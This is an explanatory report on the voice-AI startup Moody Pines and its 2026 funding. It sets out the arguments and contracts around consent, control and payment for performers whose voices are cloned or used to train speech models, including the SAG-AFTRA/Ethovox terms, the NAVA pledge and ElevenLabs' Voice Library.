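# Moody Pines' 2026 funding round and artist-controlled voice AI

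## What Moody Pines is and what its investors bought

Moody Pines is a startup that develops synthetic voices from recordings that performers agree to supply. Its founder, the speech researcher Monika Podsiadło, previously led applied research on computer-generated speech at Google. By early June 2026 the company had raised money from two American venture funds, SignalFire and Race Capital, and from S20, a Polish fund that backs very early-stage companies. The company works on the premise that a synthetic voice should stay tied to one identifiable person, who decides who may use it, for what purposes and on what terms.

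Most public knowledge of the deal comes from *Inside Moody Pines’ bet on controlled AI voices*, an article in the Polish news outlet XYZ. The article has an issue number (493) but no date. It mentions a speech that Mati Staniszewski, co-founder of the market leader ElevenLabs, gave at Warsaw's Grand Theatre "a few days ago". ElevenLabs' invitation to the event, *Warsaw Homecoming*, gives the date as 1 June 2026, and XYZ's *ElevenLabs wants AI to sound human* also places his speech in that theatre. The funding story therefore dates from the first days of June.

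The size of the round is unknown. XYZ gave no amount, valuation or terms, and it is unclear whether the three funds invested together or one after another. S20 explained its decision to invest, but the article has no statement from SignalFire or Race Capital. Two investor profiles in Tech.eu's database of European startup deals, *S20 Fund* and *S20 Team*, list other investments by the Polish fund but not this one.

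### One recording session, two products

Moody Pines works in text-to-speech (TTS), software that turns written text into spoken audio. Satellite navigation and the screen readers that blind people rely on both use it. For years the dominant technique was unit selection, in which software cut a speaker's recordings into small pieces and joined them into new sentences. Monika Podsiadło recounts in a paper listed on her Google Research profile page that this method needed many hours of recordings, which were slow and expensive to collect. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from recordings and generate the sound wave from scratch.

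A speech model learns from a training corpus, which consists of recordings and their transcripts. The recordings can come from professional actors who read selected sentences in a studio, or from "found" speech that people recorded for some other purpose. A base model is a speech model trained on many speakers. It captures what they have in common, such as which sounds go with which letters, where the pitch rises in a question and how long a pause lasts at a comma. Developers can then adapt it to one person's recordings to make a voice clone, a synthetic voice recognisable as that person's. Because the base model already covers the general patterns of speech, this takes far less audio than training a system from scratch. A voice licence is the contract that sets out who may use the clone, for what, for how long and at what price.

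An actor might spend a few days in a studio recording four hours of clean speech, including news copy, dialogue, pages of a novel, and some shouting and whispering. A company can make two things from the recordings. The first is a clone of her voice. An audiobook publisher or a carmaker licenses the clone and gives it text, and listeners hear her voice, or something close to it, in sentences she never spoke. The customer is paying for her voice in particular, and each use has a purpose and a price that she could accept or refuse.

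The company can also combine the same four hours with other performers' recordings and supply the whole corpus to an AI laboratory, which trains a base model on it. The laboratory has no particular interest in her voice and wants many speakers, good sound, varied delivery and paperwork showing that everyone agreed. The finished model may never produce a voice that her family would recognise, although her way of speaking helped to shape it. She can say yes or no before her recordings go into the corpus, but it is much less clear what she can still decide after a laboratory has trained on them. That is awkward for a company whose selling point is control. A single recording contract could cover both uses or only one, depending on its wording.

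### The founder and her company

Podsiadło told XYZ that she has worked on voice AI throughout her studies and career. An undated One Voice Conference biography, written for voiceover artists, describes her as a Tech Lead Manager at Google leading applied text-to-speech research, with more than ten years in the field. Her team worked on prosody (the rhythm, stress and melody of speech), few-shot learning (teaching a model something new from a few examples) and cross-lingual modelling (applying what a system has learned in one language to another). Of these, few-shot learning is the most directly relevant to what Moody Pines now promises.

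Her papers at Google Research include experiments on how much recorded speech a good voice needs and a study of blind and partially sighted people who use screen readers. For the study, Google ran 14 focus groups in three countries, in which 90 participants judged 95 candidate voices. Android's screen reader, TalkBack, accounted for 33% of the local synthesis requests that Google's TTS received, more than any other client, yet developers had paid very little attention to blind and partially sighted users. The study found that they used synthetic speech differently from sighted people and wanted different things from a voice. Another paper described a system that automatically works out how a voice built for one language should pronounce foreign words, without enlarging the database behind the voice.

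Podsiadło told XYZ that success for her means a voice "being the voice of a human" and fulfilling a defined function, while others in the industry settle for one that sounds human. Moody Pines therefore develops specialised models for particular uses. Data from her screen-reader work support this approach, since someone who listens to a phone all day may well need a different voice from someone who wants an audiobook narrator. The claim about a voice belonging to a human concerns rights and contracts, which her published research does not cover.

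The company builds corpora of recorded speech for AI laboratories that train their own models, and it also develops its own voice models and tools. In June 2026 those tools were not yet deployed, so customers could not judge them. XYZ does not name any laboratory that has bought a corpus, and it reports no revenue or listening tests.

Podsiadło said Moody Pines had brought in "several dozen voices" since January 2026 and that the size of her team was the main constraint. The company was operating in Los Angeles and New York and starting projects in Warsaw, where it plans to put its technology hub.

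Moody Pines says it takes no recordings from podcasts, open audio libraries or other public sources on the internet. Podsiadło believes that using such recordings raises ethical concerns. Instead, the company gets training material directly from performers, including members of actors' associations, under specific licensing terms. XYZ calls this licensing transparent but quotes no clause of it. The article also does not identify the base model from which Moody Pines makes its clones, and a clone made from few recordings owes most of its abilities to the base model. If the company starts from another developer's model, its promise about licensed recordings covers only the training it does itself, unless that developer followed the same rule.

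Podsiadło's most ambitious plan, for the longer term, is an "Airbnb for voices", a marketplace where each artist would manage a profile, accept or reject proposals and set the licensing terms. Artists would decide who may use their voices and at what price, much as Airbnb hosts do with their homes, although a voice, unlike a home, can be copied. Until the marketplace opens, an artist's control over a voice in the catalogue depends on their contract with Moody Pines.

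### What S20 paid for, and what the other funds may have wanted

Pre-seed is the earliest stage of venture funding. A fund gives a young company money in return for shares, or a right to shares later, often before the company has a finished product or much income. Many of these companies fail, so the fund spreads modest sums across a number of them and counts on a few large successes to cover the losses on the rest. Bartłomiej Gola, who co-founded S20, told XYZ that the business model and the product "are still taking shape" at this stage, so the founders' abilities matter most.

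Gola's first reason for backing Moody Pines was Podsiadło's technical and academic background. Voice AI is technically demanding, he said, and S20 needed someone who understood the difficulties and could build the product. His second reason was the market. Cars, media, consumer electronics and digital services increasingly use speech to communicate with people, and Gola expects room for many specialised firms alongside leaders such as ElevenLabs. It also helped that the company had looked beyond Poland from the start.

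Gola also pointed to how Moody Pines sources its data and develops its models. He said the company aims to make high-quality clones from relatively few recordings, and to render emotion and natural speech patterns more accurately. But he told XYZ that at the pre-seed stage these goals "remain technological assumptions", and that some of them may not work out as planned.

In Gola's candid account, the main reasons for investing were Podsiadło and the market. He hardly mentioned artists' control over their voices, except when discussing how the company sources its data, which he treats as a way for it to stand out. S20's investment is decent evidence that a professional investor rates Podsiadło highly, but weak evidence that voice clones made from few recordings will sound good. It has almost no bearing on whether artists can keep control of the clones.

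Neither the size of the round nor the amount S20 put in is known. Compabase's company directory entry, *FUND S20 Management*, lists S20's usual investment as €100,000 to €500,000, at the pre-seed and seed stages, in technology startups in Central Europe and the Baltics. The fund has its registered address in Poznań and entered the company register in June 2024. Superscout, a directory of investors, lists the same range and traces the founders to SpeedUp Venture Capital Group. The range doesn't reveal the size of a round, because other investors also contribute. Tech.eu reports that Defguard, a Polish company in which S20 invested, raised €1.2 million in a pre-seed round in May 2025, and that S20 took part in an €18 million round for the German company Peec AI that November. If S20 stayed within its limit in the Defguard round, others supplied at least €700,000.

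The American funds' motives are less clear, but Race Capital had backed synthetic speech before. In November 2024 it joined a $21 million seed round, led by Kindred Ventures and 500 Global, for PlayAI, which makes conversational voice software for businesses, developers and creators. In a statement carried by Pulse 2.0's *PlayAI*, Race Capital called voice AI "a $2 trillion market". Investors often cite such figures when they announce deals, and this one referred to voice AI as a whole, not to licensed voices specifically.

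The only hint of why SignalFire invested is a thesis it published in November 2025, *Why expert data is becoming the new fuel for AI models*. The title would suit a company that sells carefully made speech corpora to AI laboratories, but the thesis predates the first voices in the Moody Pines catalogue and is not a statement of why SignalFire invested in the company. If data was the attraction, the funds may have invested for different products, since Gola talks about clones and an investor in data would care more about the corpora. The difference matters in practice to the actor with her four hours in the studio, because it could affect which of the two products the company pushes hardest when money runs short.

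### Polish money abroad

S20's investment is also part of a wider change in Polish venture capital. Gola told XYZ that a fund can hardly earn above-average returns from companies with only a local market, and that S20 wants its companies to attract American and Western European investors later on. Moody Pines already has two American funds as investors. Roughly half of S20's 17 companies have foreign founders or developed outside Poland. A few weeks earlier, XYZ's *Polish VC funds are investing abroad more boldly* (2026) reported 15 foreign companies in the portfolio, nine of them incorporated abroad. Only the figure of nine is consistent with "roughly half", so the two articles probably define "foreign" differently.

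The national figures come from the fund Inovo.vc and PFR Ventures, a Polish firm that invests in other venture capital funds. Kuchar, Godlewska and colleagues (2026), in *Polish VC Market Outlook Q1 2026*, counted 26 investments by Polish funds in foreign companies in the first three months of 2026. The funds' own share of these investments was €56 million, compared with €50.6 million in all of 2022 and €56.8 million in all of 2024. The record year was 2025, with €128.5 million across 86 investments. The pace held in the spring, when Kuchar, Godlewska and colleagues (2026), in *Transakcje na polskim rynku VC Q2 2026*, counted another 29 foreign investments. They put the half-year total at 444 million zloty, more than in any full year from 2020 to 2024.

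Moody Pines is not typical of this trend. The average investment in the first quarter was a little over €2 million, more than four times the top of S20's usual range. PFR Ventures' *Polish VC Market Outlook Q1 2026* (2026) attributes much of the activity to deep tech and defence projects that need a lot of capital. XYZ does list S20 among the funds that invested abroad that quarter, but it doesn't name the companies, and nobody has given a date for S20's investment in Moody Pines.

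The statisticians might not even class Moody Pines as foreign. Kuchar and colleagues treat a company as Polish if it meets three of four conditions, which concern the share of staff in Poland, a Polish founder, Polish capital and how the company describes itself. Moody Pines works in Los Angeles and New York, has a Polish investor and plans a technology hub in Warsaw, so it could be classed either way. Gola has similarly said it is debatable whether startups are still Polish when their Polish founders incorporate them in the United States to get closer to accelerators and investors. He expects more such startups.

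## The case for tying every synthetic voice to a consenting person

Podsiadło's premise has wide support among people who speak for a living. SAG-AFTRA, the American union of actors, voiceover artists and broadcasters, has about 160,000 members and bargains for the principle in its contracts. The National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA) asks companies to sign a pledge based on the same idea. Companies that sell synthetic voices on these terms include Ethovox, a startup that SAG-AFTRA describes as owned and managed by voice actors, and Voices, a casting site that has matched actors with clients for 20 years.

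### From a recognisable voice to a right to refuse

A voice identifies a person. Cissy Jones, a video game and animation actor who later co-founded Ethovox, heard her voice speaking lines she had never recorded in some of the scenes that fans of the Disney series *The Owl House* had made and posted online. Jones told Miller (2025), in *In the studio with voice actor Cissy Jones*, that she asked the AI companies involved to remove her voice. Some did, but most answered that she didn't own it. Whoever legally owns a voice, listeners attribute the words to the person they recognise. If a clone of an actor's voice sells payday loans or insults somebody, her reputation suffers, so she has good reason to want a say in the script.

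A clone also competes with the person it copies. An actor sells recording sessions, and a clone can read the next script without one. Lisa Ristau, who closed her agency, Impressive Talent, says in Campaigns & Elections' *A Voice Talent Agency Shut Down. Its Owner Says AI Bears Blame* that more and more of her clients were switching to AI voiceovers, especially for the rough cuts of advertisements. She also blamed falling rates and vendors who paid very late, and nothing in her account suggests that the AI voices were clones of actors she represented.

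Supporters derive three demands from these two points: informed consent, control over purpose, and payment. When a client must bring an actor into a studio, she can turn the job down, see the script before she speaks it, and send an invoice every time. She loses all of this when the client can use a clone of her voice, unless a contract restores it. The union's agreement with Narrativ, a digital marketplace for voice performers, follows this reasoning closely. Erin Fritch, who co-chairs the union's committee on commercials contracts, told the SAG-AFTRA podcast that each member can choose whether to offer a replica for hire, and earns the same as for doing the job in person.

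The argument so far covers only clones, but Podsiadło also wants to avoid AI voices with no specific person behind them. She told XYZ that she insists on a voice "being the voice of a human", not just "sounding like a human". The best reason for her stricter position comes from Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator. In TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, he points out that a replica of a union performer brings pay and consent rights, while a wholly synthetic performer brings neither, though the two can do much the same things. A producer who has to ask and pay for a clone could therefore save money and trouble by using a voice that belongs to nobody. Rules that protected only clones would steer work towards these ownerless voices, and actors would still lose that work.

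This argument is good, but it rests only on competition, since an ownerless voice imitates no one and can't damage anyone's reputation. Plenty of workers face competition from machines and have no veto over them. Actors can add that the machine learned to speak from recordings of people, possibly including them. The case for tying *every* synthetic voice to consenting people therefore depends heavily on where the training data came from, which is also the hardest thing for an outsider to check.

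### What the demands become in a contract

Suppose the actor with four hours of recordings is negotiating a licence for her clone. The contract has to list the approved uses, which can be narrow (one audiobook) or very broad. Voices' *Find Your AI Voice* describes custom agreements that set how, where and for how long a client may use a cloned voice. On the same page, the company offers clients a licence that works across applications, models, channels and countries, and offers actors full control over price and terms. The company can keep both promises only if the actor has agreed to a broad licence, presumably for more money.

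She can bargain again when the licence expires, so a licence without an end date is close to a sale. She may also want to exclude subjects such as politics, gambling or sex, because a list of approved media ("online advertising") does little to limit what her voice can promote.

An actor has the most control over her voice when she approves each project. NAVA's *fAIr Voices*, a page that collects companies' promises to voice actors, quotes an Ethovox talent agreement that allows use only with the actor's approval for each customer and project. This works for an advertisement with a finished script, but much less well for an automated customer service agent, which generates its sentences during the call, so the actor can't review them beforehand. She can approve the purpose and forbid some subjects, but she then relies on the customer's software to stay within those limits.

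The transfer of voice replicas matters because young companies often fail or are sold. Replica Studios, an Australian company with a SAG-AFTRA voice-licensing agreement, closed on 30 June 2025 after struggling to raise money. According to MultiLingual's *Replica Studios Is Shutting Down*, it was looking for a buyer. SAG-AFTRA's *Contract Bulletin* on AI in video games explains what happens to members' replicas in such a case. Under the union's contract for independent games, consent covers one project at a time, so a new owner would have to ask the performer again before any future use.

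An actor's right to withdraw consent usually has limits. Under the Ethovox talent agreement, either side may leave on 30 days' notice, but licences the actor has already approved continue. The compromise is understandable, because customers would be unlikely to build a product around a voice they could lose in a month. But an actor who changes her mind can refuse only new customers, while existing ones keep using her voice. Enforcement is a separate problem, since she may not be able to find out if they exceed their licences.

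### The agreement between SAG-AFTRA and Ethovox

The most fully documented contract in this field covers base models rather than clones. SAG-AFTRA and Ethovox announced it on 28 October 2024, and the *Ethovox Foundational Voice Model Agreement* (SAG-AFTRA, 2024) is public in full. It calls the base model a "foundational voice model" and requires that the model have no characteristics that would let a listener recognise an individual. The public would not use this model directly.

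Ethovox must pay performers at least $563 for the first hour of a recording session and $148 for each further half hour. It pays another 18.75% into the union's health and retirement plans. To use existing recordings, it needs written consent from the performer or the estate and must pay at least the one-hour fee. Those recordings earn a share of revenue on the same terms as new ones.

That share is the unusual part of the deal. Performers together receive at least 3.6% of the gross revenue from licensing, selling or using the model, and they divide it according to how many hours of their audio it contains:

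performer's share = 3.6% × gross revenue × (performer's hours ÷ all performers' hours)

In an example with invented numbers, the actor produces her four hours of clean audio in three four-hour sessions. If each session starts again at the first-hour rate, she earns $1,451 per session and $4,353 in total. The finished model contains 1,000 hours of audio and brings in $1 million in a year. The performers' pool is then $36,000, or $36 per hour of audio, so she earns $144 for her four hours, and another $27 goes into her plans. For one year's share to match her session fees, the model would have to gross about $30 million. The pool also doesn't grow with the number of contributors, so if Ethovox doubled the recordings to 2,000 hours and revenue stayed the same, her $144 would fall to $72.

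For most performers, the session fee is the main payment and the revenue share is a small stake in the model's success. The share has good terms, though. It comes out of gross revenue, so Ethovox can't shrink it by reporting high costs, and it lasts as long as the model is in use. Ethovox must give the union a list of performers and their percentages within 60 days of adding their recordings, and report its revenue from the model every quarter. The union can inspect the unredacted books. Penalties for late payment can eventually double the sum owed.

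Performers get much less control. A performer consents for as long as Ethovox uses the model, and the agreement has no procedure for withdrawing her recording from the model. She also has no right to approve the companies that license it, although SAG-AFTRA's *Frequently Asked Questions* says Ethovox will tell the union and the performers how each company uses the model. Ethovox must bargain again before it uses the recordings for anything else.

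The strongest clause covers a sale of the model. If Ethovox transfers its rights, the performers' consent lapses until the new owner signs an agreement to take over Ethovox's obligations and the union accepts it "in its complete and sole discretion". In effect the union could block a sale, or at least make the model risky to own. An individual actor has no such power, so if the union accepts a buyer she dislikes, her recordings still go with the model.

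Nobody seems to have tested these terms in practice. In March 2025 Jones told Miller that she was still raising money to build the training data, which would take "a lot of time and a lot of money". She said she needed investors who cared about ethics, while "everybody wants huge ROI". The agreement was due to expire on 31 October 2025 unless both sides extended it. Neither side appears to have announced an extension, a finished model, a payment to performers or a closure. The agreement shows that a union and a company could write a payment formula for base models, but not that the formula can support a business.

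### The fAIr Voices pledge

NAVA's pledge covers training, consent, control, compensation, security and sourcing. It gives performers only "reasonable control" over the types of work their clones can do, within limits the parties agree on in advance.

The sourcing requirement is much stricter. A company must certify that it creates its synthetic voices without third-party technology and that it builds all its base models on voices it ethically sourced itself. This closes a large loophole, since a startup could otherwise build a properly licensed clone on a model that someone else trained on scraped podcasts.

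Read literally, though, NAVA's rule also bars a company from building on another firm's fully licensed model, the kind Ethovox planned to offer. An AI laboratory that trained on a corpus from Moody Pines would also break the rule, because someone else had sourced the voices. Requiring proof of consent, whoever made the recordings, would protect performers equally well and let small companies share the cost of a base model.

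Many signatories give up little by signing the pledge. LA Casting, Leonardo Audio and the studio group soundBOX all state that they don't create or use synthetic voices. The pledge matters much more for Moody Pines, which has also signed, because it includes a commitment about the origin of the company's base models, which the XYZ interview didn't fully cover.

The company's own answers to NAVA are less specific. It says it doesn't train on an actor's voice without explicit approval, and needs the actor's consent before anyone broadcasts an AI model of that voice. It promises "full control" through a "proprietary model of shared IP" (intellectual property), but doesn't explain who owns what. Shared ownership and full control don't obviously fit together. On sourcing, it mentions the actors' consent but doesn't name a base model.

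Moody Pines says it pays actors for creating training data, then offers residuals and licence fees each time an AI model of their voice is used. The promise clearly covers clones, but it's unclear whether it covers the corpora that the company builds for laboratories, so actors who record for those can be sure only of the initial fee. Under the Ethovox agreement, by contrast, performers receive a share of what a base model earns.

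### What the union has won since 2025

SAG-AFTRA's larger contracts apply the same principles to everyday work, using the term "digital replica" for a clone. The commercials contracts that members voted on in May 2025 forbid advertisers to train AI on performers' data without consent and require consent before anyone creates a replica. Using a replica to generate a performance costs 1.5 times the session fee, plus the usual holding and use fees, according to SAG-AFTRA. A clone therefore costs more in session fees than the actor in person, so an advertiser needs some other reason to use one. The contracts also contain provisions meant to remove the economic advantage of synthetic performers.

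The video game contract, which members ratified in July 2025 and which runs until October 2028, has the most detailed rules on consent. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's summary, *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, explains that a studio must get consent in a separate document or a specially signed rider. The studio must describe the use in reasonably specific terms, including whether the replica will generate dialogue live and whether the part involves profanity or slurs. The studio pays by the line, at roughly ten words a line. Within 90 days of release, it must report which characters used a replica and how it calculated the pay.

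Davis+Gilbert's *SAG-AFTRA's New Video Game Agreement* (2025) notes that these rules apply only if the output is "objectively identifiable" as the performer, and that the contract doesn't define the phrase. A studio that altered a clone until nobody recognised it might owe the actor nothing, even though it had started from her voice. The argument from identity doesn't cover that case, just as it doesn't cover base models.

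Davis+Gilbert also describe an exception that could matter to Moody Pines. If a licensing platform supplies a replica made from material created outside the game contract, and the performer has authorised this, the studio doesn't need its own written consent from her. The parties negotiate the price, except for live generation. The actor then relies on her licence with the platform for most of the protections the union contract would otherwise provide, so a careless clause in that licence could leave her without some of them.

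The film and television deal that the union reached with the studios in May 2026 is mainly about screen actors, but it also addresses the problem Crabtree-Ireland raised of synthetic performers with no owner. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections* explains that a producer has to show that value over both a live union performer and a replica of one. Producers also can't use a performer's replica to replace that performer during a strike. The contract doesn't define "significant additional value", so the effect of that condition will probably depend on how arbitrators interpret it.

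The most recent deal for voice actors covers television animation. *SAG-AFTRA TV Animation Deal Boosts Wages, AI Protections* (Lang, 2026) lists expanded AI protections, annual wage increases and better residuals among the deal's gains. Members had ratified the four-year contracts by the end of October 2026, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts* (Ray, 2026).

### Consent from people who can't afford to refuse

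This argument assumes that performers can say no. Jones advises actors to read their contracts and push back, adding, "You might not get the job, and that's okay." That may well be okay for an actor with a BAFTA and years of steady work, but someone with rent due and no other offers may have to accept an AI clause to get the job. NAVA concedes that the power to protect performers often lies with their producers and clients.

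Actors also have little time to decide. Under the 2025 commercials contracts, advertisers must give 48 hours' notice before the work needed to create or use a replica, or less if they hire the performer later than that, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). In June 2026, Voices launched a service that supplies recordings for cloned customer service voices. Lagonsin (2026), in *Voices launches AI customer service voice platform*, gives its average hiring time as under 24 hours. That speed suits the buyer but leaves an actor little time to ask a lawyer about a licence that may outlast the job by years.

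The union responds by putting some terms beyond individual negotiation. The Ethovox agreement becomes part of every performer's contract, and no performer may waive or reduce its terms. An actor desperate for work can't accept less than 3.6% because Ethovox may not offer it. The video game contract also stops studios, in most cases, from collecting consent for future games when they first hire someone. Performers had leverage behind these rules because by April 2025 they had been on strike against the game companies for more than nine months.

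This protection applies only under a union contract. The Ethovox agreement covers only the United States, but Moody Pines is also starting projects in Warsaw. The company hasn't publicly mentioned a collective agreement that sets a minimum rate. Artists would control their own terms on its planned marketplace, but many artists with similar voices could undercut one another until the going rate was very low, even though all of them had consented.

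Base models pose a harder problem because a laboratory needs enough varied voices but can usually do without any particular one. If an actor refuses and a thousand other people sign, she faces the same synthetic competitor and gets no share of its revenue, so signing may be her best choice even if she wishes nobody would. The right to refuse still helps her, because without it the laboratory could take her recordings and pay nothing. But individual consent can't settle whether the model should exist or how much contributors should earn from it in total, and performers can bargain over those questions only as a group.

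## The cases for open marketplaces, for training on public speech and for refusal

If Podsiadło's "Airbnb for voices" opens, it will compete with ElevenLabs' Voice Library, an established marketplace where, ElevenLabs says, more than 10,400 people earn money from clones of their voices. ElevenLabs promises them consent and control, much as Moody Pines does, but whether the promises are equivalent depends on how the marketplace works.

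### From upload to payment in the Voice Library

The actor with four hours of clean recordings would need a paid subscription to clone her voice and offer it in ElevenLabs' catalogue. The company's *Payouts*, a guide for voice owners, recommends uploading around two hours of audio. After an identity check, ElevenLabs trains a Professional Voice Clone, its most faithful kind, usually within a few hours. Users can share only these clones, not voices that AI invented or enhanced, according to ElevenLabs' *How do I share a voice?*. Every voice that a user offers should therefore come from a real person, as Podsiadło wants, though ElevenLabs also adds its own voices to the catalogue.

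Next she chooses her terms, which ElevenLabs' promotional article lists as the permitted uses, a price tier and a notice period of up to two years. The contract, ElevenLabs' *Voice Library Addendum* (2026), gives her less. The company calculates her pay from factors it determines itself, including how many characters customers generate, which subscriptions they have and how long her notice period is. The only content limit the contract covers in any detail is Live Moderation, a filter that checks customers' text for prohibited subjects and that ElevenLabs doesn't guarantee. If she switches it on later, it applies only to customers who add her voice after that. ElevenLabs may offer finer settings on its website, but in its sharing instructions "use case" is a label that helps customers find a voice, not a restriction on how they use it.

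Staff then review the voice for slurs, celebrity references and other policy breaches. Once they approve it, any customer can add it to an account and generate speech without asking her. Free users can use it for non-commercial purposes, but she earns money only when paying customers use it. If a business uses her voice for an automated agent that talks to its customers, she earns at most one cent a minute.

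The notice period determines how quickly she can leave. If she sets none, every customer loses access as soon as she removes the voice. Otherwise, as ElevenLabs' *What is a notice period?* explains, she must choose between three months and two years, and she earns more for a longer period. She can lengthen the period later but never shorten it. After she withdraws the voice, new customers can't find it, but those who had already saved it can generate new speech until the period ends. If she chooses two years and withdraws the voice in January 2027, they can do so until January 2029. Customers can keep using the audio they have already made.

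Customers have a fair reason to want notice before a voice is retired. Articulate, which makes software for online courses, told its users how to prepare for the retirement of some ElevenLabs voices. Their existing audio would keep playing, but they couldn't generate new audio in those voices after April. A company halfway through a series of lessons would have to finish it with a different narrator.

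### Project-by-project approval, for the famous

ElevenLabs runs a separate Iconic Marketplace for celebrities, estates and fictional characters, including Michael Caine, Judy Garland and the Transformers robot Optimus Prime. ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed* explains that a customer describes the project, audience and intended use, and the rights holder decides whether to go ahead. If so, the two sides sign a licence that should define the uses, territories and timeframe. ElevenLabs warns that the process can take several weeks or longer. PYMNTS's *ElevenLabs Lets Brands Rent History’s Most Famous Voices* likens the arrangement to a talent agency because the rights holder must approve each commercial use and sign terms before anyone generates audio.

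ElevenLabs therefore already has the accept-or-reject procedure that Podsiadło plans, but it reserves it for famous voices and directs "emerging voices" to the Voice Library. The reason is probably cost, since a fee for Michael Caine can cover weeks of correspondence that an audiobook costing its author under $100 can't. Moody Pines wants to give ordinary working actors the same veto, so it will have to spend very little on each decision. Artists could set standing rules, such as accepting all audiobooks and refusing all politics, but the more decisions they automate, the more the platform will resemble the Voice Library.

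### What an open marketplace offers

The best argument for the Voice Library is that it brings in people whom the voiceover business leaves out. ElevenLabs' article profiles Brad Barlow, who runs programming at an Idaho radio station. For years he had wanted to do character voices but couldn't break into the profession. He now has 20 voices on the platform. Jessica Anne Bogart, an experienced animation actor, welcomed a market with "no agents, no middlemen, no gatekeeping". Some customers who found her voice clone have since booked her for live sessions.

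Customers gain too. Simon Patrick, who publishes his daughter's novels, couldn't afford the $3,000 or more that each audiobook used to cost. An author can now make one with a marketplace voice for under $100 in credits. The catalogue covers 32 languages and dozens of accents, so a small company can produce a training course in several languages without organising a recording session in each country. Patrick also says that some of the authors who come to him have dyslexic or partially sighted readers, who can now listen to their books.

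ElevenLabs says its creators have earned $22 million, but it picked these people to promote its product, so they are a poor guide to what most creators earn. The argument doesn't depend on star earners, though. An author who can't spend $3,000 would not have hired a narrator. With a cheap clone, readers get an audiobook, the clone's owner gets a small payment and no actor loses a job. If the author had to wait for approval, the book might never get made. In exchange, the actor gives up the chance to look at a script before her clone reads it.

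### Why developers train on public recordings

A clone also depends on a base model, and some developers build theirs largely from speech other people have put online. *Raon-OpenTTS* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the best evidence for doing so. The team, from the South Korean games company KRAFTON and several universities, assembled 615,000 hours of English speech, 335,000 of them from YouTube. They removed background music from the YouTube audio, separated the speakers, cut the recordings into clips of 3 to 30 seconds and transcribed them with speech recognition software. They trained models with and without the YouTube material and had them imitate voices from short samples. They measured intelligibility by counting the words a speech recogniser got wrong in the results.

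With YouTube in the training data, errors fell from 7.62% to 6.15% when the sample was spontaneous conversation and from 3.43% to 2.63% when it was emotional speech, but rose from 4.21% to 6.79% when it was noisy. Overall, errors fell only slightly, from 3.73% to 3.53%. The model trained with YouTube had also learned from more than twice as much speech, so this test can't show whether the variety of the data or the amount made the difference.

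A fairer comparison held the amount of training audio at 47,000 hours. Training on a mixture of sources produced fewer errors overall than training on a single collection (3.09% against 3.33%) and reproduced the speakers' voices more closely. It produced slightly more errors with clean, studio-like samples, the kind an audiobook narrator would supply. Variety therefore seems to help, but only modestly. Neither test included a corpus that performers had licensed for training, so the results don't show how much a company like Moody Pines loses by refusing public recordings.

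Using only speech recorded by paid actors certainly leaves less to train on. Recording 615,000 hours would take about 154,000 actors at four hours each, nearly as many as SAG-AFTRA has members. At the rates in the Ethovox example, their session fees would come to about $670 million. Even 47,000 hours would take almost 12,000 actors and $51 million. Moody Pines had several dozen voices in June 2026, so it must either train on far less speech or start from someone else's model.

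A wide range of speech is also difficult to buy. Actors in a studio rarely mumble, interrupt each other or talk over traffic. One of the main speech sources in *Scaling Open Discrete Audio Foundation Models* (2026) is Yodas, a collection of more than 370,000 hours from YouTube in over 100 languages. *NaturalVoices* (2025) collects spontaneous and emotional speech from podcasts, which Moody Pines rules out as a source.

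Developers can also argue that a large model learns how people speak in general and doesn't store individual voices. The Chinese electronics company Xiaomi trained the model in *MiMo-Audio* (2025) on more than 100 million hours of audio. Given a few examples, the model could convert one person's voice into another's or change the style of a recording, although its training data didn't include those tasks. *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (2026) describes a model that can combine a speaker's voice with a recording quality even if the two never occurred together in its training data. The actor's four hours would be one part in 25 million of Xiaomi's total, and leaving them out would almost certainly make no audible difference.

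Staniszewski described something similar at ElevenLabs in a podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *ElevenLabs’ Mati Staniszewski*. His team let its model learn which characteristics distinguish a voice instead of programming it to look for the speaker's sex or age. He also said that good audio is much scarcer than good text and seldom comes with an accurate transcript, let alone a record of the emotion in it. ElevenLabs had voice coaches train people to label how speakers said things. Public recordings are therefore only raw material, and a company with fewer hours of audio could make up some of the difference with better labels.

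Supporters of training on public speech can also argue that nobody owns a vocal style, such as a husky tone or a slow drawl. Actors have always picked up such habits from each other, and a model trained on thousands of voices does much the same. This is persuasive about style, however the courts rule in the lawsuits over training. But developers train on copies of particular recordings, which took work from the people in them. A model that has learned the general features of speech can also imitate one person from a short sample, as Xiaomi's and KRAFTON's models do, so learning general features does not protect individuals from imitation.

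Ed Newton-Rex, who left Stability AI over its use of copyrighted material and now certifies models built on licensed or public domain data, said in Axios' *For AI firms, anything "public" is fair game* (2024) that "publicly available" doesn't mean anyone agreed to AI training. Kim and colleagues partly answer this objection by using YouTube material under a Creative Commons licence that lets others reuse it with credit. But the person who uploads a video isn't always the one speaking in it, and someone who released a lecture for reuse ten years ago probably wasn't thinking of voice models.

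### Why some performers won't license at all

A performer can agree with everything SAG-AFTRA says about consent and still refuse to license a clone because it would take work from colleagues. When an actor is busy with one job, the next client hires someone else, but her clone can do any number of jobs at once. The other actors never agreed to this, and they get no compensation under her contract with the platform.

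ElevenLabs' own sales material supports them on this. The company tells game developers that they can cast characters "without booking a single studio session", and some of those sessions would surely have gone to actors. PYMNTS raises the same problem with the Iconic Marketplace, where working actors compete for some jobs with the licensed voices of celebrities and historical figures. Even when an estate gives valid consent for the use of a dead star's voice, a living narrator can still lose the booking.

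The size of the loss depends on how many buyers would otherwise have hired a person. Patrick probably wouldn't have, but a game studio with a budget might have. Bogart's live bookings are evidence against the refusers' argument, although one successful actor's extra work doesn't show that actors benefit overall. ElevenLabs gives no figures that would settle the question.

The effect of refusal also depends on how many performers refuse. An actor who refuses alone keeps her own voice off the market, which may be all she wants, but she does almost nothing to preserve demand for human performers, because customers can choose from thousands of other voices. To protect human work in general, performers would have to refuse together. SAG-AFTRA has instead chosen to make replicas expensive, as in its commercials contracts.

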